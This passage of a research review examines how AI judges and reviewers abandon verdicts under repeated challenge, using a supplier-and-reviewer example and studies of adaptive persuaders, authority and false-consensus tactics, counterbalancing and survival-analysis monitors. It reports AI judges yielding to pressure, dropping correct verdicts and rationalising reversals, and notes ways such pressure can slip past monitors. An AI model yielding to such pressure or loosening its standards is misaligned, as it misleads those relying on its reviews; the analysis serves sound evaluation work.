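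Suppose the buyer's reviewer scores the evidence in each section from 1 to 5 and needs at least a 4 to approve it. If the supplier's objections raise the score for section 3 from 2 to 3, the section still fails, so an alarm tied to the final decision doesn't go off. One more point would then turn the fail into a pass. Logging the score at every turn would reveal the first increase.

Cycling through all four scripted tactics worked worse than repeating the false consensus alone in 13 of the 14 tasks. In the exception, two-way AEGIS, cycling worked better by about one percentage point. This counts against the idea that the effects of varied objections add up. The team thinks the weaker tactics dilute the strong one. Another possibility is that a judge that has already restated its verdict against a weak challenge may then be less likely to change it, as Gemma was when its first answer was visible.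 The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the second would be another reason to have the reviewer judge the evidence before it reads the author's arguments.

### Whether the movement improved the verdicts

Some of these flips could have been improvements, for instance if an argument pointed out something the judge had overlooked. Five of the six datasets have correct-answer labels, so the team could sort the flips on those five. Of these flips, 56–63% were corrupting at L1 to L5, and 70% were at L6.

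The five datasets, two scales and six levels give 60 combinations. In three of them, flips were corrective significantly more often than not: L2 and L3 on five-point WildGuard, and L4 on five-point ToxiGen. The team concludes that challenges lowered accuracy in the other 57. That slightly overstates the result, because a combination without significantly more corrective flips can still be too evenly split to show that accuracy fell.

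The shares themselves need some care. On a two-way scale, giving up a correct verdict is always corrupting and giving up a wrong one is always corrective. Let $a$ be the share of first verdicts that were correct, $f_c$ the flip rate among those, and $f_w$ the flip rate among the wrong ones. The corrupting share is then

$$c = \frac{a f_c}{a f_c + (1-a) f_w}$$

If 60% of the first verdicts were correct and the judge flipped right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 60% of its flips would be corrupting. If 80% were correct, the same corrupting share would mean that the judge flipped wrong verdicts at about 2.7 times the rate of right ones. It would then be showing some discernment but would still lose accuracy, because it started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

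In either case accuracy changes by $w(1-2c)$, where $w$ is the overall flip rate and $c$ is the corrupting share. A flip rate of 26% with a corrupting share of 60% lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A flip rate of 54.5% with a share of 70%, roughly the situation under the adaptive persuader, lowers it by about 22 points. These figures are illustrative because the published shares pool both scales. The same arithmetic applies in the paper's worked example, where a judge gets three of five items right, the persuader flips all five, and accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

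*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured the two flip rates separately, on arithmetic questions with known answers. It compared each challenge with a control that deleted only the user's objection. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, a difference of 51 percentage points. It mainly corrected itself by redoing the calculation, which it rarely did without a challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly flipped without showing any work and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points.

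Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the less stable judges in *Jagged Judges*, so the same model can correct itself on a sum but give way on a question of hedging or style. Checking whether an auditor's report is attached to section 3 is more like checking a sum. If the supplier objects to a rejection, the buyer's AI reviewer can look for the report again, and telling it to do so before answering might encourage the behaviour seen on sums. Neither study tested such an instruction on documents.

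The challengers in the Meta study opposed every first verdict, right or wrong, whereas the supplier contests only rejections. If most of the reviewer's rejections are correct, most of the flips the supplier can obtain will replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Counterbalanced tests, which push for each answer equally often, would not reproduce that imbalance either, though they help separate the effect of pressure from a judge's own leanings.

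### Towards leniency or strictness

Posture drift in the supplier's case means leniency, so the direction of the flips matters. That direction depended on the scale. On the five-point scale, every criterion except refusal, six of the seven, moved mostly towards permissive verdicts such as "safe" or "not toxic". On WildGuard, for example, 77% of five-point flips were permissive, averaged over the six levels, compared with 51% of two-way flips. Two-way flips leaned restrictive overall, most strongly on the two political criteria, where it is debatable which answer should count as restrictive.

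The challengers always pushed against a judge's first verdict, so if a judge began by calling most items harmful, most of its possible flips were permissive. That could explain some of the pattern, although the items were the same on both scales. The team says its results cannot establish a cause.

The wording of a yes/no question can affect which way a model shifts under pressure. Huang and Zhang asked for the same moral judgment in two ways, so that "no" meant opposite things, and found that pressure often raised the share of "no" answers to both. Answers shifted towards "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations of model and challenge, and towards "yes" in 9. This bias would make a reviewer stricter under pressure if its checklist asks whether a section meets the standard, and more lenient if it asks whether a section has a defect.

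### Which items moved

The team looked for an easy way to predict which verdicts would flip under pressure. The best predictor was the size of the majority among the nine judges before any pressure. Verdicts tended to survive on items where eight judges had agreed and to flip where the judges had split five to four. The rank correlation between majority size and flip rate averaged 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency over repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments swapped places. The correlation with majority size had the expected sign in all 84 combinations of task and level, though it was practically zero in one of them (hedging on five points, under L6).

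Getting one verdict from each of nine judges costs about as much as running one judge ten times, depending on the models, and is more informative. A correlation of 0.59 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so jury agreement can help choose which items to check further but cannot replace that check.

Judges also flipped more often on items that human annotators disagreed about. Under L4, 26.6% of the two-way verdicts flipped on WildGuard items where all three annotators had agreed, and 37.0% flipped where one had dissented. The flip rate therefore partly measures how difficult an item is. That also fits the high rates on MAGE, where a judge has to guess from style who wrote a text and cannot check its guess. Difficulty is less of an excuse for the flips on items where the annotators were unanimous.

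Passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a judge will pass the others. The items that flipped under the adaptive persuader correlated only loosely (0.33 to 0.40) with those that flipped under any script. The judges that resisted the persuader best on average also varied most from dataset to dataset, so a judge with a good average may still give way easily on some tasks.

### Limits, and the appeal nobody isolated

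For most of the datasets, the team chose difficult, borderline items, where flips are more likely. To test the effect of this choice, they repeated the two-way WildGuard task on 100 randomly drawn items. Flip rates at L1 to L5 fell by 5 to 13 points. The false consensus, for instance, flipped 16.3% of verdicts, down from 29.0%. The rate under L6 hardly changed, at 70.3% compared with 69.7%. The adaptive persuader could evidently move verdicts on ordinary items too, at least in this dataset and on this scale.

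Each task has only about 100 items, so the figures for a single judge on a single task are imprecise. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a professional moderator would hold out better under the same ten turns. It also doesn't cover code review or long-document review, and the team expects that results on such expert tasks could be quite different.

A larger gap between the study and the supplier's case is that each conversation covered only one item. The judge never moved on to new material with its earlier concessions still in view, which is how the reviewer's standards slipped between section 2 and section 6. The results show how judges change a verdict under repeated challenge, but applying them to standards that loosen from one item to the next requires a further inference.

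No arm isolated the appeal to consistency, either. On the two safety datasets, WildGuard and HH-RLHF, the persuader's instructions listed precedent and the judge's own inconsistencies as points it could raise. Some of its challenges were therefore probably appeals to consistency, but the team did not count them separately. The instructions for MAGE and Paired Prompts mention neither, and the persuader succeeded about as often there (on 73% of items, against 75% on the safety datasets). This weakly suggests that such appeals were not essential to its success, though the tasks differ in many other ways and a capable persuader might think of the tactic without a prompt.

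*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the missing arm. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions, and whenever a model was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option. In one of two conditions, they also told the model that it had produced this argument itself in an earlier session. With that claim added, the average flip rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. The rate rose by 7 points for GPT-5.1 and by almost 19 for a small Qwen model, but by less than 1 point each for Gemma and the smallest Llama model (which already flipped 97% of the time).

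The added statement was true but misleading, because the model had written the argument after being told to defend a wrong answer. The supplier's references to section 2 are true but misleading in a similar way. However, Nikeghbal and colleagues reminded models of an argument about the same question, while the supplier cites a concession on a different one, so the 7-point rise only roughly indicates how much the supplier's appeals might add.

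### Results on newer models

Several of the nine judges now have successors, and two later papers test some of these newer models on answering questions rather than judging. Huang and Zhang included Claude Opus 5, which barely changed its moral verdicts after a single objection, even on items where its own answers varied from run to run. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less steady. An opposing opinion changed its verdicts 25.5 percentage points more often than the control did, and about 92 points more often on the ten items where it was most divided. The newer models still differ in steadiness, as the judges in *Jagged Judges* did, and their verdicts are still easiest to change on uncertain items.

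*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A model played a user who persistently defended either a false factual premise or a stereotype, writing each new objection in response to the last reply. A run ended when the model under test asserted the user's claim as a general truth. The table gives the share of 100 items on which each model had asserted the claim by a given turn.

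| Model | False premise: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |

The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of items on which the model did not state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also did the scoring, which could have biased the results in its favour.

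Most of these models had not reached a plateau after ten turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three steadiest judges in Meta's study, did worst here, so a model that is stable as a judge may not be stable in an argument about facts. When Tang and colleagues restricted the simulated user to four tactics instead of 24, DeepSeek's final rate fell from 92% to 81%. A wide choice of objections seems to help a challenger that picks each one to suit the last reply, although cycling through objections at random did not help the challenger in Meta's study.

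The team also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 (firmest) to 0. Falling scores did not reliably predict that a model would later give in, because some models recovered after a partial concession. An operator who treats every drop as a sign that the model will give in would raise many false alarms.

In turns where a model gave in and its written reasoning was available, that reasoning still contained the correct position 50–89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of claim. If reviewers yield in the same way, a check that only asks them to repeat their standards would not detect the shift.

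## Challenging a verdict after it has been given

The challengers in Meta's study always argued against the judge's first verdict, so a judge that flipped could have done so because it followed the challenger or because any challenge makes it waver. *Stability vs. Manipulability*, a smaller study from June 2026, includes a test that distinguishes these explanations.

Most AI judges give one verdict and never receive a reply. *Jagged Judges* points out that automated moderation could be an exception, because a user may appeal and the judge may then reconsider after reading the user's counterargument. A buyer's reviewer is in the same position when a supplier disputes a rejected section.

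### The judges and the controls

The team took 100 prompts, each with two competing answers, from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two public chatbot benchmarks. The judge chose which answer was better and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. This task leaves more room for judgment than checking whether an auditor's report exists.

The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both old models. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Some newer models change their verdicts far less often. When Huang and Zhang replayed moral verdicts by GPT-6 Astra, it changed 2 of 24,000. The percentages for the two older judges are therefore a poor guide to current reviewers, and the study is valuable for its design, which an operator can repeat with any model.

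In the two controls, repeating the identical request changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Low numbers were expected because the team had set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in their choice of words. Other set-ups are noisier. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a comparison on the Arena-Hard benchmark without changing anything and got a different outcome for 21.2% of prompts, although the two models were closely matched, which makes changes more likely. Operators need to know how often their own reviewer changes its verdict on an identical request before they blame an author for a changed verdict.

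### When every challenge opposed the first verdict

The team challenged the judges' verdicts by expressing doubt, reporting that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons for a particular answer. In the first test, every challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge cited outside experts.

People had stated a preference on 86 of the 100 pairs. The judges' first verdicts agreed with those preferences 67% of the time, and their verdicts after the authority challenge agreed 48% of the time, which is about chance. "Right" here means only that a verdict matched human taste. Across all challenges, the judges gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. Because 68% of the first verdicts were right, 64% of the flips were corrupting (from right to wrong).

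### Reversal and steering

In the first test, the judge had to choose between two answers, and the challenger always favoured the one the judge had rejected, so every reversal also counted as a move towards the challenger's answer. That result could come from a steerable judge, which adopts whichever answer the challenger names, or from an unsettled judge, which becomes less sure of its verdict when anyone questions it, regardless of the answer named.

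Counterbalancing tells them apart:

1. Record the judge's first verdict on each pair.
2. Choose the answer that the challenge will favour without regard to that verdict, for instance by tossing a coin. About half of the challenges will then favour the answer the judge already chose.
3. Issue the challenge and record the new verdict.
4. Count how many verdicts changed. Then count how many match the named answer, and compare that with the number that match it after a neutral request to reconsider.

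Suppose each judge gives eight verdicts. Four challenges name the answer it rejected and four name the answer it chose.

| | Steerable judge | Unsettled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Changes when the challenge names the rejected answer | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Changes when the challenge names the chosen answer | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All changes | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Verdicts matching the named answer before the challenge | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
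| Verdicts matching the named answer afterwards | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Both judges changed a quarter of their verdicts, but only the steerable one moved towards the named answers. The team measures steering as

$$DS = P(z^{(c)} = t) - P(z^{(n)} = t)$$

where $t$ is the named answer, $z^{(c)}$ the verdict after the challenge and $z^{(n)}$ the verdict after neutral reconsideration. In the example, $DS$ is 0.25 for the steerable judge and 0 for the unsettled one.

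### Unsettled, but not steered

In the counterbalanced test, the judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, and 31.7% under the appeal to authority. Verdicts matched the named answer 51.3% of the time after neutral reconsideration and 49.4% after a challenge, which gives a $DS$ of −0.018 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The challenges made the judges' verdicts less stable but did not, on balance, move them towards the named answer. Agreement with human preferences fell only from 63.7% to 60.5% under the authority challenge and did not fall under the other two.

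If neutral reconsideration again left every verdict in place, 8.8% of all verdicts changed towards the named answer and 10.6% changed away from it, since the two groups add up to 19.4% and the first is smaller by 1.8 points. The judges therefore changed about 18% of the verdicts that a challenge opposed and about 21% of those it favoured.

It is odd that a judge abandons an answer just as often when the challenger prefers it, and confusing wording may be partly responsible. The authority challenge includes a claim that experts disagree. If that claim remained when the challenge named the judge's own answer, the message contradicted itself, and a judge that reacted to the disagreement would move away from its answer. When Kumaran and colleagues gave a model advice that plainly agreed with its first answer, the model never changed that answer.

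The results of the two tests are also hard to reconcile. Opposing challenges reversed 49% of verdicts in the first test but, by the calculation above, only 18% in the second. Counterbalancing changes how many challenges oppose the first verdict, but it should not change how often an opposing challenge reverses it. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the wording or the selection of pairs, so the drop from 49% to 19.4% does not measure the effect of counterbalancing alone.

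The team combines both quantities in a robustness score, $1 - (PS + DS)/2$, where $PS$ is the share of verdicts changed and a negative $DS$ counts as zero. The counterbalanced result scores 0.903, which is high for judges that changed almost a fifth of their verdicts. The two parts are more useful separately, because a judge that reversed every verdict under a balanced set of challenges would still score 0.5.

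### Why posture drift needs steering

In the supplier's case, posture drift goes in one direction, towards accepting weaker evidence. A reviewer that wavers under any challenge has a different fault. Its verdicts are unreliable, but its standards have not changed. It might drop a correct rejection when the supplier objects, and it might just as easily drop a correct acceptance when someone questions it.

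Since the supplier contests only rejections, every reversal by such a reviewer would be an acceptance, and the record would look like growing leniency. To check whether the standards had moved, the buyer could run copies of the review in which the challenger is randomly assigned to argue for acceptance or rejection of each section. If arguments for acceptance raise the number of acceptances and arguments for rejection lower it, the reviewer is steerable. If verdicts change equally often in both directions whichever side the challenger takes, the reviewer is only unsettled.

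The distinction also affects the remedy. A rule against reopening a verdict without a new document would limit the harm from an unsettled reviewer. It would not be enough for a steerable one, because the supplier can attach its argument to the first submission of a section and could sway the reviewer before it gives a verdict.

Even a positive steering result would prove drift only if the effect carried over to sections that nobody had argued about yet. Neither this study nor Meta's tested that.

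### Steering does appear elsewhere

Other experiments found clear steering, mostly in small models answering questions. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six open models answer multiple-choice questions, inserted six lines of text, and asked again. The models changed 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines asserted a wrong answer, 25.7% when the lines repeated the correct answer, and 19.7% when the lines were neutral reminders to read carefully. The 41-point gap between wrong and correct assertions is steering. But extra text evidently also makes these models change correct answers even when it agrees with them, which makes the 21% in the counterbalanced test a little less strange.

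Steering is easier to see in questions with more than two options, because a model can abandon its first answer without adopting the challenger's. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that differed only in whether they named an answer. In three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found similar results with short factual questions. A challenge that named no answer made the model's answers unstable but did not move them in a particular direction. When the user supplied an answer, the model shifted towards it, whether it was right or wrong.

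Among recent commercial models, the two weaknesses seem largely separate. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who merely disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points and a mild dispute moved it by 5, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points respectively. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). On a two-way question, disputing one answer also implies the other, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of steering, as counterbalancing would. It does show that a reviewer's resistance to "are you sure?" is a poor predictor of its resistance to an author who proposes a verdict.

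A model that changes its verdict under pressure may sometimes be returning to its usual view. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which the model's first verdict was one it gave only occasionally. When the user then stated a contrary opinion, nine of the ten models moved back towards their more common verdict, by 33 to 77 points, and most of the other challenges had a similar effect. If the reviewer accepted section 2 by this kind of fluke, almost any challenge might reverse the decision, but the supplier has no reason to make one.

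### Three challenges in a row

*Stability vs. Manipulability* also challenged each of 59 verdicts three times, first with doubt, then with authority, then with evidence. After each challenge, it counted how many differed from the original verdict.

| After the challenge | Verdicts that differed from the first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 6 | 10.2% |
| Authority | 23 | 39.0% |
| Evidence | 11 | 18.6% |

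The share would have kept rising if pressure simply accumulated. Of the 27 verdicts that changed at least once, 16 had returned to the original by the end. The reported average of 1.89 challenges before a first flip implies that 6 verdicts first flipped under doubt, 18 under authority and 3 under evidence.

The order was the same every time, so nobody can separate the effect of the third step from the effect of evidence. The evidence was also counterbalanced, so some of it presumably supported the judge's first answer and would help restore it. A supplier that always argues for acceptance provides no such correction, and under Meta's adaptive persuader, which always opposed the first verdict, the number of flips kept rising for ten turns. The three-step result does show that an additional challenge doesn't always push a judge further from its first verdict.

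### Confidence and explanations as warning signs

Asking a reviewer how sure it is may not help an operator catch fragile verdicts. The judges here always stated a confidence between 70 and 100, even for verdicts they later reversed. Their confidence averaged 89 before the challenges and 82 afterwards. In the first test, confidence fell in 81% of reversals, but by then an operator who logs verdicts can already see the reversal.

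Confidence computed from a model's answer probabilities did little better in Hu and Qu's experiment. Its median score for predicting which answers would flip was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a harmful flip, the models gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92.

A model's stated confidence can sometimes help predict whether it will give way. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models with lower initial confidence gave way more often, and their confidence fell over several rounds before they gave way. But asking for a confidence score made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The wording of the first answer may offer a clue without the need to ask for a score, since Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models were more likely to reverse longer and more hedged answers later.

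In the GPT-4o study, a second judge's opinion was a better guide than stated confidence to whether a verdict would hold up when challenged. The two judges reversed 43% of their verdicts under opposing challenges when they had initially agreed, compared with 75% when they had disagreed. They had disagreed on only 17 pairs, but the result is consistent with the nine-judge majorities in Meta's study. The 43% rate is still high, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict will hold.

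The explanations judges give for a reversal also need to be read with caution. After a reversal, the judges usually wrote new reasons instead of correcting the old ones, and the overlap between the two explanations averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team reads this as rationalisation after the fact, which may be right, but a judge that had found a real mistake would also need different words to defend the opposite verdict. Hu and Qu offer somewhat better evidence of rationalisation, because their models usually justified a flip by discussing the question and didn't mention the inserted text that had caused it.

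*Stability vs. Manipulability* suggests requiring a judge to identify a substantive error in its first verdict before changing that verdict, but does not test this. For section 3, the supplier's reviewer would have to say that it had overlooked the auditor's report on backups, and a person could then look for that report.

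## Gradual and sudden change compared in long conversations

The supplier moved the reviewer in small steps, which seem more dangerous than large ones because each step looks minor. Wang and Koch's results on moral dilemmas suggest the same. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) reports the opposite for factual questions. A sudden change from one user message to the next made a wrong answer much more likely, while change that had built up since the start of the conversation seemed to protect the model. The paper, last revised in February 2026, uses survival analysis, a method best known from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment.

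### Survival analysis with five conversations

Suppose a buyer runs five conversations with an AI reviewer and counts a failure the first time the reviewer accepts a section without an auditor's report. Conversation A fails at turn 2, C at turn 3 and D at turn 4. B covers a short document and ends after turn 2, and E runs for all four turns, both without a failure. Statisticians call B and E "censored", because the buyer knows only that they had not failed before they ended.

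The hazard at turn $t$ is the chance of failing at that turn, given no failure so far. If $T$ is the turn of the first failure,

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

To estimate it, the buyer divides the failures at a turn by the number of conversations that reached that turn without failing. The survival curve gives the share expected to last beyond each turn, and it comes from multiplying the chances of getting through every turn so far:

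$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr)$$

| Turn | Conversations at risk | Failure | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | none | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | A | 1/5 | 80% |
| 3 | C, D, E | C | 1/3 | 53% |
| 4 | D, E | D | 1/2 | 27% |

A simple count would put survival at two in five, or 40%. The curve ends at 27% because B never faced the two riskiest turns and so can't count as having survived them. An operator who compares reviews would need this correction because documents differ in length.

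A Cox model relates the hazard to features of the conversation, which can change from turn to turn:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline hazard shared by all conversations, $x_i(t)$ is the feature, and $e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means the feature doubles the hazard, and a ratio below 1 means the feature lowers it.

Let $x$ be 1 when the author's latest message changes the subject abruptly, and 0 otherwise. At turn 2 only A receives such a message, and A fails. At turn 3 nobody receives one, so that turn says nothing about the effect. At turn 4 only E receives one, but D fails. Writing $\theta$ for the hazard ratio, the chance that the one failure at turn 2 fell on A is $\theta/(\theta+4)$, and the chance that the one at turn 4 fell on D is $1/(1+\theta)$. The Cox estimate is the value that makes the product of the two largest:

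$$L(\theta) = \frac{\theta}{\theta+4} \times \frac{1}{1+\theta}$$

That value is 2. The baseline hazard cancels out, so the buyer can estimate the effect of abrupt messages without knowing how risky each turn is in general. Five conversations are far too few to trust the estimate. The product is 0.111 at a ratio of 2 and 0.100 at a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

### How the study measured change

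The data come from MT-Consistency, a benchmark from an earlier paper, *Firm or Fickle?* by Li, Miao and colleagues (2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question, and if it is right, a scripted user challenges the answer up to eight times, using eight fixed kinds of message. Some only ask whether the model is sure, others claim expertise or insult the model, and two name a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 700 questions in 39 subjects. Newer models have since overtaken them. The researchers defined failure as the first answer that differed from the correct one, and treated conversations with no failure in eight rounds as censored.

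The paper reports 36,951 turns but not the number of conversations. At eight turns each, there would be about 4,600 conversations, which is plausible if the nine models initially answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly. But the test set, supposedly a fifth of the conversations, has only 140, which implies a total of 700, so it is unclear how many conversations the estimates are based on.

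To measure change, the team turned each user message into a vector $e_t$ that encodes its meaning. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the cosine distance (the measure Mishra and colleagues also use) between one message and the next. Cumulative drift is the running total:

$$D_{p2p}(t) = 1 - \cos(e_{t-1}, e_t), \qquad D_{cum}(t) = \sum_{s=2}^{t} D_{p2p}(s)$$

A third measure compares the new message with the whole conversation before it. The statistical models also included message length, subject, difficulty and the language model used.

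### Sudden change raised the hazard

Besides the Cox model, the team fitted accelerated failure time (AFT) models, which estimate how much a feature lengthens or shortens the time before failure.

| Kind of change | Effect on the hazard (Cox) | Effect on the time to failure (AFT) |
|---|---|---|
| From one message to the next | Raised it, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o | Shortened it, to about 0.15 of its length for GPT-4o |
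| Accumulated since the start | Lowered it (ratios below 1) | Lengthened it, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the model |

Li and colleagues conclude that how fast meaning changes matters more than how far it changes in total. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that slow change is more dangerous than sudden change.

If drift entered the model on its raw scale, the factor of 4.7 applies to a full unit of distance, roughly the step from an identical message to an unrelated one. A step of 0.3 would multiply the hazard by only 1.6. A Cox model also assumes that the ratio is the same at every turn, but the team's test rejected that assumption for prompt-to-prompt drift, so 4.7 is an average over an effect that changes. The figure is also relative, so a hazard of 1% would rise only to 4.7%. For this reason, *Standardised survival probabilities*, a guide to reporting such analyses,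 favours giving survival at fixed times as well.

Other results fit the idea that varied messages sway models more than repeated ones. In *Firm or Fickle?*, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the user repeated one message, but it fell sharply for Claude and Qwen when the user went through all eight messages. Mixed tactics also moved Meta's judges more than any single mild tactic did. But both comparisons were between variety and repetition, and neither included a user who changed approach gradually.

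### Why earlier jumps can look protective

The survival data contain no gradual conversations either. All eight messages attack the same answer, and every conversation has had the same number of attacks by any given turn. One conversation can therefore have more cumulative drift than another only if its jumps were larger. The Cox model accounts for the latest jump separately, so the protective effect comes from large jumps earlier in the conversation. A conversation that moved in small steps would have low cumulative drift and, by the same estimate, less protection.

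Li and colleagues attribute the protection to adaptation, in which a model that has withstood several shifts handles the next one better. Another explanation is that the conversations most likely to fail have already dropped out of the sample.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 100 conversations. The model holds its answer weakly in 50 conversations per group and would never give it up in the other 50. The first group gets a large jump, which overturns 40 of the weak answers, and the second gets a small one, which overturns 10. At the next turn, both groups get the same message, and it overturns half of the remaining weak answers. That is 5 failures among 60 surviving conversations in the first group (8%) and 20 among 90 in the second (22%). The large jump seems to have cut the hazard by more than half, but no model adapted. The jump had already removed most of the weak answers.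 Over both turns, the first group lost 45 conversations and the second lost 30.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* calls it depletion of the susceptible, and *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that it arises even in randomised trials. The team adjusted for subject, difficulty and model, which removes some of the bias but can't remove the part caused by differences between individual questions of the same difficulty.

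The same mechanism might explain an odd passage in the paper. The passage describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, against 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. This is hard to reconcile with a protective effect unless, as in the example, high drift goes with more failures overall but a lower hazard among the surviving conversations. The passage could also be a mistake, since the accompanying table seems to group conversations by predicted risk.

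The team treats the agreement between the Cox and AFT models as evidence that the protection is real. But the AFT models use one summary of drift per conversation. If that summary covers every turn up to the failure, longer conversations will have more cumulative drift simply because they have more turns, and drift would appear protective even if it had no effect. One AFT model also has a reported prediction error of 0.000 at turn 8, which is hard to believe for a real forecast.

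The finding about sudden change seems more reliable because it concerns the message the model has just read, but it too has a rival explanation. The statistical models did not include which of the eight kinds of message the user had sent. A message that names a wrong answer may differ more in wording from the previous one and also be more persuasive. If so, an effect of the message's content could be mistaken for an effect of drift.

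### A first wrong answer and a lowered standard

The supplier's reviewer first fails at section 2, so an analysis of first failures would stop there. It would miss the slide in sections 3 to 6, which is what makes the case worrying.

The drift measures also track things other than the reviewer's standards. Moving from staff training to backups changes the topic, so it would register as a fairly large step. Accepting the supplier's own summary in place of an auditor's report might hardly register, because both texts are about the same backups. A model that gives up a correct fact has not necessarily changed its standards, and the same is true of an unsettled judge.

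A fair test would give every reviewer the same final section, after earlier sections in which the evidence weakened either gradually or all at once. Researchers would assign the two versions at random and compare how often the final section passed, counting every review that began so that early failures stayed in the comparison. They could measure appeals to consistency in the same experiment. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses a Cox model with yes/no features that switch on once an agent has come across leaked benchmark material. For a reviewer, the feature could switch on when the author first mentions an earlier acceptance, but the hazard ratio would show a causal effect only if authors made such mentions at random times.

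### When conversations fail in other studies

A falling hazard, meaning the chance that an agent that has held out so far gives in at the next step, is easy to misread in pooled data. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials in which an agent chose, at each of 20 steps, between a small reward now and a larger one at the end. At the first step 6.2% took the small reward, and by the end 17.6% had, so the hazard after the first step averaged about 0.7% per step. This drop may mostly reflect impatient agents leaving first, rather than agents growing more patient as they wait, because the models differed widely. GPT-4o mini gave in 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more than 4,500 times. The average also hides that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, became vulnerable again late in the run.

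Eight turns may also be too few. *One Battle After Another* (2025) followed sessions of up to 50 turns in which a model had to keep track of interleaved topics and instructions. Half of the best models' sessions had failed by around turn 15, and half of the other models' sessions by around turn 10. MiniMax-M2 at first did about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell behind after turn 10, so a study that stopped at turn 8 would have rated the three about equal. However, these were failures to follow instructions as complexity grew, and no one was pressing the models to change a verdict.

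### Warning before the first failure

A prediction can be useful even when its cause is in doubt. Li and colleagues turned an AFT model into a monitor that estimates, at each turn, the chance of a failure within the next two:

$$\text{Risk}(t) = 1 - \frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)}$$

In the five-conversation example, the risk after turn 2 would be $1 - 0.27/0.80$, or about 67%.

Of the 140 test conversations, 88 failed. The monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those, typically two turns ahead, and gave false alarms in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. A plain threshold on drift caught 62% of the failures and gave false alarms in 32% of the other conversations. Because nearly two-thirds of the test conversations failed, about 87% of those the monitor flagged were failures. If only 5% of an operator's reviews went wrong, the same rates would produce nearly five false alarms for every true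 one.

The team ran the monitor only on finished conversations, and nobody acted on its alerts. The monitor also relies on the earlier estimate that accumulated change is protective. In a long exchange like the supplier's, each new topic would add to the total, so the monitor could rate the conversation as safer while the standards slipped.

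## Earlier scores and author replies in repeated reviews of a document

When a section fails review, its supplier usually sends a new version, and an automated pipeline may give the reviewer that version along with the old score. Scientific refereeing is similar, except that the author also replies to the referee before the second score. In both cases, the reviewer sees an earlier judgment of the same work.

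### An old score beside an unchanged answer

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) at the messaging company Infobip tested how an earlier score affects an LLM judge's new one. Anchoring is the human tendency to pull an estimate towards a number just seen, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune and then guess what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They guessed 25% after the wheel showed 10, and 45% after it showed 65.

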